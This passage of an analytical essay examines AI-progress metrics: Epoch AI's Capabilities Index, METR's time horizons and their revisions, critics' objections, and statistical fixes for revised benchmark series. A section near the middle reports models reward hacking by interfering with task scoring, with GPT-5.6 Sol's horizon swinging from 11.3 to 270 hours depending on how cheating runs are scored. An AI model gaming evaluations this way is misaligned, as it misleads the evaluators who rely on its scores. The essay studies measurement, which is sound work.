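- A new model scores 80% on the new benchmark and has not taken the old one.

The middle model is 2.2 units above the old model on the old benchmark, and the new model is 2.8 units above the middle model on the new benchmark. The new model is therefore 5.0 units above the old model, although they have no test in common. The new model's expected score on the old benchmark is 99.3%, which is too close to the ceiling for an accurate measurement.

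The slope matters because one more point of ECI can raise scores by very different amounts on different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, with ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Since November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*, it has used a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each. An AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, so one with only very high or very low scores has no ECI. This rule reduces the effect of ceilings and floors, but it also means Epoch AI needs a steady supply of harder tests to rate the strongest models.

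### How past estimates change

Because the index estimates all its values together, an error in one score can change the estimates for models that never took the affected test. In the three-model example, suppose leaked items inflated the middle model's score from 80% to 90%. Correcting it would put the new model 4.2 units above the old one instead of 5.0, even though the new model's own scores would not change.

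When many models link the benchmarks, one wrong score has a much smaller effect. A correction that multiplied every model's odds of success by the same factor would lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty without changing the models' capability estimates. Contamination does more damage when it affects only newer models, because their inflated scores can appear in the index as greater capability.

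Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's ECI can shift when other results are added, even if its own data stay the same. These shifts can be small, as two editions of the ECI table show.

| Model | ECI in an edition with data to December 2025 | ECI in a later edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.43 | 136.64 | 0.21 |
| o1 | 142.28 | 142.67 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.03 | 144.63 | 0.60 |
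| o3 | 146.76 | 147.06 | 0.30 |

The revision to o1's ECI is small compared with its uncertainty interval in the earlier edition, which runs from 139.9 to 143.8. The pace of progress from o1-mini to o3 changes only from 17.5 to 17.6 points a year. The release date given for Gemini 2.5 Pro also changed, from 9 April to 31 March 2025. The changes in ECI cannot be traced to particular corrections, because the earlier edition also included older models under looser rules.

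Epoch AI currently fixes the ECI scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, whatever data are added. It chose these values to give the scale convenient numbers and may revisit them as it adds models and benchmarks. With these scores fixed, the average pace between the two releases is 17.7 points a year by definition. If contamination inflated GPT-5's results, GPT-5 would stay at 150, but each point would stand for a larger difference in capability. Progress in other periods would then look slower in points. Comparing the pace in two periods gives a ratio that does not depend on the size of a point, but the inflated results could still distort it.

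### Did the index speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The analysis covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Only 17 of them set a new record, and Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to those 17 scores.

Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for a bend in the trend and chose the one that gave the closest fit, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after, an increase of 85%. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the models, the later pace was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one in 90% of the estimates, and 90% of the estimated dates for the bend fell between March 2023 and August 2024.

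The Akaike criterion favours the bent line over a straight line (43.6 against 48.8, where lower is better), but this comparison does not show how much the result depends on the least certain scores. Four of the 17 records date from before 2023, and their uncertainty intervals extend 14 to 22 points below the estimates. The table shows the results of refitting the bent line after changing those four scores, with the bend kept at 8 April 2024.

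| Change to the four scores from before 2023 | Slope before the bend (points a year) | Slope after the bend (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 points lower | 10.6 | 15.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 points higher | 6.1 | 15.7 | 2.6 |
| Left out | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |

The later slope hardly changes, but the earlier one varies a great deal. Epoch AI says its conclusions are substantially the same without the early data. Progress does still speed up, but the size of the speed-up more than triples. The speed-up would disappear only if all four scores were about 14 points too high. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the 90% figure.

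A single jump in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, could also produce the bend. A line with a constant slope of 8.8 points a year and a 7-point jump at that date has an Akaike criterion value of 44.2, almost as good as the bent line's. The 17 scores therefore can't show whether progress became permanently faster or reasoning models brought a one-time gain.

Later results favour a lasting change in pace. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models. If there had been only a one-time jump, the pace should have returned to about 9 points a year.

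Growing inflation is harder to rule out. To explain the whole speed-up, inflation would have to start in April 2024 and grow by about 7 index points a year, reaching 11.5 by November 2025. That would raise a score of 50% to 71% on a test with WeirdML's slope and to 92% on one with ARC-AGI's slope. Inflation would have to be this large on average across the benchmarks in the index. In the comparison of older and newer open models, training on the test task added about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Inflation could plausibly explain part of the speed-up but is unlikely to explain all of it.

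False ceilings would have the opposite effect. The ECI formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model would score 100%, so faulty items can make the strongest models look weaker than they are. If these items lowered the scores of recent models more than those of earlier ones, the real speed-up was larger than the index shows.

Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% in October 2024 according to Epoch AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that this may not be independent confirmation. Benchmarks and models develop in response to each other, so the same distortion could affect both measures.

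Epoch AI found no speed-up in one measure, an index based on the second version of WeirdML, which a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. This result is consistent with the speed-up being largest on tasks that developers had trained for. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

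The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Krakauer tested this on four benchmarks and found that a single common factor explained 92% of the variation between models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% for those released after September 2024. The later group had only four models, so the drop is weak evidence that abilities are diverging. If they are, an index made up mostly of coding and mathematics tests will rise faster than one with a broader mix.

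*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, describes a version of the index that uses four separate abilities instead of one number. It starts from the premise that a single scale of difficulty cannot fit both people and AI systems, because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI.

### Time from launch to saturation

Commentators often cite how quickly models conquer new benchmarks as a sign of rapid progress. FrontierMath Tier 4, for instance, went from about 5% to 97.6% in some 14 months, though repairs to faulty items contributed. How long a benchmark lasts also depends on how it was built, as the ECI formula makes clear:

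years from 5% to 95% = 5.9 / (benchmark slope × ECI points gained a year)

Benchmarks can saturate at different speeds even when models improve at the same rate. If models improve by 14 points a year, a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope would take about 2 years to go from 5% to 95%, and one with WeirdML's slope would take over 5 years. If the ARC-AGI-like benchmark started at 25%, it would reach 95% in about 1.4 years.

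Designers also build new tests from questions that current models fail, which can make scores rise early on even if models have not improved. Suppose a designer writes 1,000 questions, tries a model once on each and removes the ones it answers correctly. The model has a 20% chance of success on half of the questions and none on the rest. It will answer about 100 correctly, leaving 900 on which it has scored zero. About 400 of those are questions it has a 20% chance of answering, so on a second run it would get about 80 right, or 9%. A later model with the same ability would also score about 9% and appear to have made progress.

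Retesting the original model after the questions are final would give a fair starting score, but the new benchmark would still cover tasks on which models were unusually weak. Models can improve faster on these tasks than they do in general, because developers now have a well-known weakness to work on.

A combined index reduces these problems by accounting for difficulty, but it depends on the same tests. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated, and acknowledges that developers can optimise for some of them. If developers concentrate on the unsaturated tests, the newest part of the index will overstate general progress. Researchers could estimate the overstatement by comparing those scores with results on varied tests that developers had no reason to target.

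## METR's time horizon and its revisions

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and estimated a long-run doubling time of about seven months. METR has since changed its tasks, harness and curve-fitting, which altered horizons it had already published.

### From task results to a horizon

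METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors averaging about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours. METR mostly relies on expert estimates for tasks without reliable human times.

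A model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's human time, and σ is the same function that Ho and colleagues used for benchmark scores. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

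horizon at success rate p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

If β, the slope of a model's success curve, is 1, the model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, and if β is 0.6, it is a tenth. The two horizons are therefore not independent measurements. One of the original paper's main authors explained in a note for METR that a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because its curve becomes shallower.

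Some tasks are variations on one another, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

METR calculates confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

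On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt on about a third and failed in every attempt on another third, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons against their release dates. The METR note describes the slope of this line as much more reliable than any single horizon, and says it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Calculated from only GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, the doubling time is 172 days with the half-second value and 215 days with the three-second value. A line fitted to many models would move less, but the difference is not negligible.

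### January 2026: new tasks and a new harness

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and changed the description or human completion time of 53 others, often because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also replaced its own harness, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. The table gives the doubling times before and after these changes.

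| Models released | Original tasks (days) | Revised tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The best-known figure, the doubling time since 2019, stayed the same partly because METR did not re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and kept their old horizons. Among the models it re-estimated, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. These changes lowered the middle of the series and raised the end, which left the average slope unchanged but made the later part steeper. The revision therefore strengthened the evidence that progress had sped up.

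METR described progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under the revised estimates, but 20% is about how much the doubling time fell. The number of doublings a year rose 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8.

The change of harness seems to explain little of this. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. Such differences would steepen a trend, but Opus 4.5 moved slightly the other way, and three models that METR ran on the new tasks in both harnesses had similar horizons in each. The version of GPT-4 that fell by 35% had run only in Vivaria, so the new harness cannot have caused its drop. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, which slightly changes what the trend measures.

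The new doubling time of 131 days lies just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR warns that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks used for the new estimate came from the old set.

The revision also increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which made the horizon estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

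### March 2026: the penalty on steep curves

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. Instead of simply finding the values of h and β that best explained the results, its software had been maximising

10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the passes and fails. Subtracting β² from it penalised steep curves, so every fitted curve was slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

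Weak models moved in the opposite direction. To see why, suppose the results fix a model's success rate on tasks of length t₀, and let L be the logit of that rate. Rearranging the formula for the curve gives

ln h = ln t₀ + L/β

A smaller β makes h longer for a strong model, because most of its results are successes, which makes L positive. It makes h shorter for a weak model, whose L is negative, and has little effect when L is close to zero.

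For example, a strong model that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 7.2 hours if the curve's slope, β, is 0.7 and 10.1 hours if β is 0.6. A weak model that succeeds on 20% of four-minute tasks has a 50% horizon of 33 seconds if β is 0.7 and 24 seconds if it is 0.6. By making the curves shallower, the penalty had therefore raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which made the trend too steep.

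The effect on the slope was still small. A 20% cut in a time horizon removes 0.32 doublings. At one doubling every 89 days, two years contain 8.2 doublings. Removing 0.32 from the end leaves 7.9, or one every 93 days. If the cut affected only the last of eleven evenly spaced models, a least-squares fit would give a doubling time of about 91 days.

### How much one horizon can move

After the correction, METR tested how much the result for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, depended on other choices. The table gives some of the results. The last column assumes a two-year trend with a doubling time of 89 days and shows how that doubling time would change if only the final horizon fell.

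| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Change | Two-year doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, standard curve | 11 h 59 min | – | 89 |
| Every attempt under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h | −25% | 94 |
| Same β for every model | about 8 h 20 min | −30% | 95 |
| Adjustment for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 97 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −40% | 98 |
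| Private tasks with noise adjustment | 5 h 20 min | −55% | 104 |

Counting every attempt at a short task as a success lowers Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon, even though it raises the model's success rate. The model sometimes failed very easy tasks, and the standard curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Without them, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubles to more than two hours.

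METR tried about a dozen other curves and fitting methods. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. METR also checked how well each method predicted results on a family of tasks left out of the fit. The method that predicted best used the same β for every model, and it gives a horizon 30% below the published one.

The private-task result raises the question of contamination. The descriptions and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks are public. Leaving these out changes most models' horizons by only 5–10%, but it reduces Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from five machine learning research tasks that METR took from the RE-Bench benchmark. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed.

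Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks did not show that Opus 4.6 had memorised RE-Bench. The model was also good at similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. METR therefore thinks the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect a time horizon. Anthropic's answer doesn't rule out training on other tasks of the same kind, which could have the same effect as training on the public ones.

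METR is least certain about the task lengths. It estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, since some tasks rank among the longest only because their times were overestimated. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose and extrapolated back to zero noise. The adjustment made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 but cut Opus 4.6's by 36%. The adjustment is very uncertain, since adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. A simpler test, which treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task,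 cuts recent horizons by 10–15%.

None of these choices removes the apparent speed-up since 2024. The doubling time measured over two years would return from 89 days to 196 only if the final horizon were about 22 times too long relative to the first. The lowest estimate for Opus 4.6 from METR's tests is 5 hours 9 minutes, and the published horizon is only about 2.3 times that.

### Beyond the longest tasks

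METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the revised task set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The set has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and strong models succeed on many of the longest ones. A good estimate needs both failures and successes. With few failures, the 50% point depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. For example, if a model succeeds on 90% of eight-hour tasks, its horizon is 185 hours if the curve's slope, β, is 0.7 and 311 hours if β is 0.6, and the set has no tasks long enough to check either figure.

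Opus 4.6 was already close to this limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the confidence interval for its time horizon as 5 to 66 hours. Its horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee argues that this apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success. A 50% success rate is too low for much practical work, and the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview was only about four hours. But the 80% horizon is a poor substitute for harder tasks because METR derives it from the same curve as the 50% horizon, and the choice of curve affects it more. Measuring 99% success would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, by the METR note's estimate, and almost none of them could be faulty.

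### Runs in which the model cheated

A model can sometimes pass a task without doing the intended work, for example by interfering with the scoring. METR calls this reward hacking. According to the METR tracker, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review those runs and decide whether to change the score.

In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours under one way of scoring cheating and more than 270 hours under another. The gap is at least 4.6 doublings, or more than 13 months of progress at one doubling every 89 days. This scoring choice mattered more for GPT-5.6 Sol than all the choices METR tested for Opus 4.6.

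The lower figure would mean that GPT-5.6 Sol was no better than Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher would mean that the horizon doubled about once a month between the two releases. The choice of figure matters less over a longer period. Measured from GPT-4o, which had a horizon of about five minutes in May 2024, the doubling time is about 110 days with the lower figure and 66 days or less with the higher.

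Counting a run in which the model cheated as a success inflates its horizon, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. But it might have succeeded honestly if cheating had been impossible, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Fixing the task and rerunning the model would give a fairer result. If newer models cheat more often, either rule can distort the slope of the trend, because the error will grow over time.

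The higher figure also has the problem common to all horizons above 16 hours, since it is roughly nine times the length of the longest task in the set.

### Critics of the data and the curve

Critics often say that the trend depends on very few tasks. In 2025, the horizons of leading models rose from about one hour to about four, but the original set contained only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every two- to four-hour task. Critics also pointed out that METR had published the topics of its tasks, so developers could train models on similar tasks.

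METR staff replied that many different curves produce the same exponential trend, and that the evidence for it covers six years. Task lengths in the set span a factor of about 10,000, so an error in one part of the range has little effect on the long-run slope. This defends the seven-month doubling time well, but it is weaker support for the faster pace since 2024, which depends more on the long tasks. A colleague of the METR note's author raised the same concern, that if METR has systematically misjudged the length of long tasks, it may also have misjudged the acceleration in 2025.

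Errors in the human times may matter less than critics feared. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the series to allow for uncertain times and failed human attempts. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28–47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The analysis could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and METR's trend would understate progress.

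Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human testers were a small and biased sample of METR's peers. But if the testers were unusually slow or fast, every horizon would be off by about the same factor, which would not change the doubling time.

Treating every doubling as an equal step has a more serious problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

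Leading models crossed most of that flat stretch in 2024. The horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May to about 40 minutes for o1 in December, doubling roughly every 70 days. It then doubled roughly every 100 days from o1 to Opus 4.6, so part of the faster growth in 2024 may come from the scale. The later pace was still about twice the average since 2019.

Critics have also shown that four trajectories fit the revised data to December 2025 about equally well but give very different forecasts: a steady exponential, two curves that accelerate and one that levels off. METR replied that including models from 2019 onwards helps narrow the choice. In its original paper, an exponential fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. But when one critic added the older models, the four trajectories still fitted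 almost equally well.

### Benchmark tasks and everyday research

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and allow automatic scoring. Everyday work often lacks all three. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons varied, and those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's time horizons with data from inside AI companies. It estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap was expected, because METR's human times are for people new to a project, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster.

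Naam also argues that AI is improving much more slowly on real work than METR's trend implies. The data support this at 80% success, but less clearly at 50%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with the two groups placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The calculation is rough, especially for the 80% horizon, which is far shorter than the tasks used. It suggests that agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

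METR's next revision, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addressed both the shortage of long tasks and the narrow range of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

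Newsroom America says the doubling time in METR's original chart was four months. The original figure was seven months, and four months is closer to the pace of recent years.

### How forecasters use the series

Before the revisions, the series could support a fairly cautious view of AI progress. In August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat but not much faster than before. He had thought that very fast progress might bring an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5's original horizon of 138 minutes was 1.8 doublings short of eight hours, and its revised horizon of 214 minutes was 1.2 doublings short.

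"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" predicted that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030 if the long-run pace continued. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 is 3.8 doublings short of that. A doubling time of 196 days gives early 2028, while 89 days gives January 2027. Starting from the private-task horizon of about 7 hours would delay these dates by about five months and two months, respectively. The choice of trend therefore changes the forecast date more than the disagreement over the model's horizon does.

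Other forecasters get around the shortage of long tasks by converting scores from a different scale into time horizons. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured up to September 2026, the horizon would double every 130 days. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the most capable models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These estimates depend on the relationship found on METR's shorter tasks also holding for longer ones, and they provide no evidence that it does.

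The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Its model allows each doubling to take less time than the one before, which makes the forecast extremely sensitive to how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If the next doubling takes 89 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 890 days, compared with 1,780 days if each takes 5% less. According to the METR note, changing the corresponding parameter in the AI Futures model can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating it.

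## Estimating a trend from a record that has been revised

When a benchmark has changed, analysts can try to correct the trend estimate in several ways, some of which don't improve it. These methods are easy to compare on an invented series with a known slope.

Suppose the best system's true ability starts at −1 logit and rises by exactly 1 logit a year, and an evaluator tests the best system every six months. In the first four tests, 20% of the items are faulty and score every answer as wrong. The evaluator repairs these items before testing the next two systems.

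| Year | True ability (logits) | Version | Published score (%) | Logit of published score | Score on corrected version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | Old | 21.5 | −1.29 | 26.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Old | 30.2 | −0.84 | 37.8 |
| 1 | 0 | Old | 40.0 | −0.41 | 50.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Old | 49.8 | −0.01 | 62.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | New | 73.1 | 1.00 | 73.1 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | New | 81.8 | 1.50 | 81.8 |

A straight line fitted to the published logits rises by 1.14 a year, which overstates progress by 14%. Between years 1.5 and 2, the published series gains 1.01 logits, more than twice as much as in any earlier half-year. An analyst unaware of the repair would probably report a sudden acceleration. The next table gives the slope under each way of handling the version break.

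| Treatment of the version break | Fitted slope (logits a year) |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.14 |
| Re-run all four old systems | 1.00 |
| Re-run only the third and fourth systems, and keep the old scores of the first two | 1.14 |
| Re-run only the third and fourth systems, and leave out the first two | 1.00 |
| Use only the four scores on the old version | 0.86 |
| Fit one line with a constant step at the break | 0.87 |

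### Re-running the old systems

Backcasting here means running the first four systems on the corrected version. It gives the last column of the first table and the correct slope. It works only if the evaluator can still run the same systems, but companies withdraw old models, and a commercial service may keep a model's name while changing the model behind it. A new harness can also put old models at a disadvantage if its developers designed it around the abilities of newer ones.

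Partial backcasting can leave the slope as wrong as before. If only the third and fourth systems are still available, re-running them moves the false jump from year 2 back to year 1, and the slope stays at 1.14. Leaving out the two systems that cannot be re-run gives the correct slope from the remaining four points. Epoch AI re-runs only recent, high-scoring models on FrontierMath, which is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a trend line should not mix those results with older ones from the previous settings.

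The re-runs also make it possible to keep the missing systems in the trend. The third system scored 40% on the old version and 50% on the new one, and the fourth scored 49.8% and 62.2%. In both cases the old score is about 0.8 times the new one, so dividing the first two systems' old scores by 0.8 estimates what they would have scored on the corrected version. Like the earlier estimates for FrontierMath, this assumes that the faulty items lowered every system's score by the same proportion.

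### Fitting around the break

If no old system is available, an analyst can fit the trend within one version. The four old scores give a fairly precise slope of 0.86, but it is too low because faulty items compress differences on the logit scale. The two new scores give the correct slope of 1.00, but on a test with 100 items the standard error would be about 0.7, which is too large for the estimate to be of much use.

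A step term uses both parts. The analyst fits

logit(score) = a + bt + sV

where t is the date, b is the yearly slope, and V is 0 before the version break and 1 after it. The coefficient s absorbs the jump. In the invented series, however, b comes out at 0.87, hardly better than the estimate from the old version alone. The step would have to be the same size for every system, but the faulty items lower the first system's score by 0.29 logits and the fourth's by 0.51.

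Faulty items lower the ceiling, so it is better to fit a ceiling:

score = c / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

with c equal to 1 on the corrected version and estimated from the data on the old one. Without noise, this recovers both the ceiling of 0.8 and the slope of 1.00. With real data and few points, a low ceiling and a shallow slope can fit almost equally well, so an independent count of the faulty items helps.

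A constant step is more suitable when a new harness multiplies every system's odds of success by about the same factor. But it can hide real progress. If a much better kind of model appears in the same month as the new version, the step includes that gain too, and only re-running some old systems can separate the gain from the effect of the new version.

### Treating extreme scores as bounds

Treating scores capped by a measurement ceiling as exact can make progress seem to level off. Suppose all the systems have now taken the corrected test, and the series continues for three more half-years. The true scores are 88%, 92% and 95%, but the evaluator considers anything above 90% unreliable and reports the last two as "at least 90%". If an analyst enters both as exactly 90%, the slope falls from 1.00 to 0.86.

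A censored regression treats these scores as lower bounds. Under a proposed trend line, it calculates the probability of the exact value for each ordinary score and the probability of any higher value for each bound. A line with a slope of 1.00 predicts values above 90% for both systems, so it fits them well, and the analyst recovers the correct slope.

Lower bounds can rule out slow progress, but they give little information about how fast progress was. If every recent score is a lower bound, a steady trend and a sharp acceleration fit the data almost equally well. Contamination can also make a bound invalid. If a contaminated model scores 93%, its true score may still be below 90%.

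A run with technical failures also gives bounds on a model's score. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch's procedure generally marked such problems as incorrect. The published score was 2%, with a margin of 2 points for sampling error. The score could have been as high as 19% if Grok 4 had solved all eight. An analyst who starts the Tier 4 trend with this score should therefore treat it as a range.

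### Modelling random error

Even a perfect correction leaves random error. If each system in the invented series takes 100 items and the errors are independent, the corrected slope has a standard error of 0.11, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.78 to 1.22. The uncorrected estimate of 1.14 lies well inside that interval. Testing each system on 1,000 items would reduce the random error but not the bias. The interval around the uncorrected estimate would then run from 1.06 to 1.21 and exclude the true slope, making an analyst more confident in a biased estimate.

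Random error can also steepen a frontier series if more models compete for the record each year, just as testing more variants privately can inflate LMArena ratings. If each score had a standard error of 0.2 logits and the number of equally able competitors grew from two to ten over two and a half years, luck would add about 0.08 logits a year to the slope.

One remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for its period, with the least precise estimates moving most. Zhu uses this method, called regression calibration, in one version of the AI price index:

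adjusted ability = μ + λ(measured ability − μ), where λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here μ is the average ability of models from the same period, τ is how much their true abilities vary, and s is the standard error of the measurement. If τ is 0.4 logits and s is 0.2, λ is 0.8, so a model that measured 0.5 logits above average is estimated to be 0.4 above. The method would also lower the estimate for a model that really was exceptional, and could hide the start of an acceleration. METR's adjustment for uncertain task lengths deals with error in the tasks instead of the scores.

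Zhu did not know which treatment of error was correct and published results for three, each with and without the six benchmarks suspected of contamination. The six estimates of the yearly fall in AI prices at constant quality ranged from 29% to 59%, and four of their confidence intervals excluded zero. The method chosen in advance, applied to every benchmark, gave an estimate of 40%, with an interval from 10% to 59%. Prices probably fell, but the data don't support a precise rate.

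### A range for contamination

Analysts can do the same for contamination. They rarely know what share p of the items leaked, but they can turn round the earlier formula for leaked items and calculate the score on clean items for several plausible values:

clean score = (observed score − pm) / (1 − p)

where m is the accuracy on leaked items. The table takes the corrected scores from the invented series as the observed ones and sets m at 95%.

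| Share leaked to the first four systems | Share leaked to the last two systems | Slope of clean scores (logits a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.00 |
| None | 10% | 0.95 |
| None | 20% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.13 |

An analyst who thought that up to 10% of the items might have leaked, but didn't know when, would report a slope between 0.95 and 1.13. If the analyst considered only leaks to new models, the range would be too low. The range accounts for leaked items but not for training on the style of the test. It also assumes that models remembered 95% of the leaked items they saw, which may not be true of a weak early model. Results from private tests or newly written replicas can narrow the range.

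### Dated snapshots in economics

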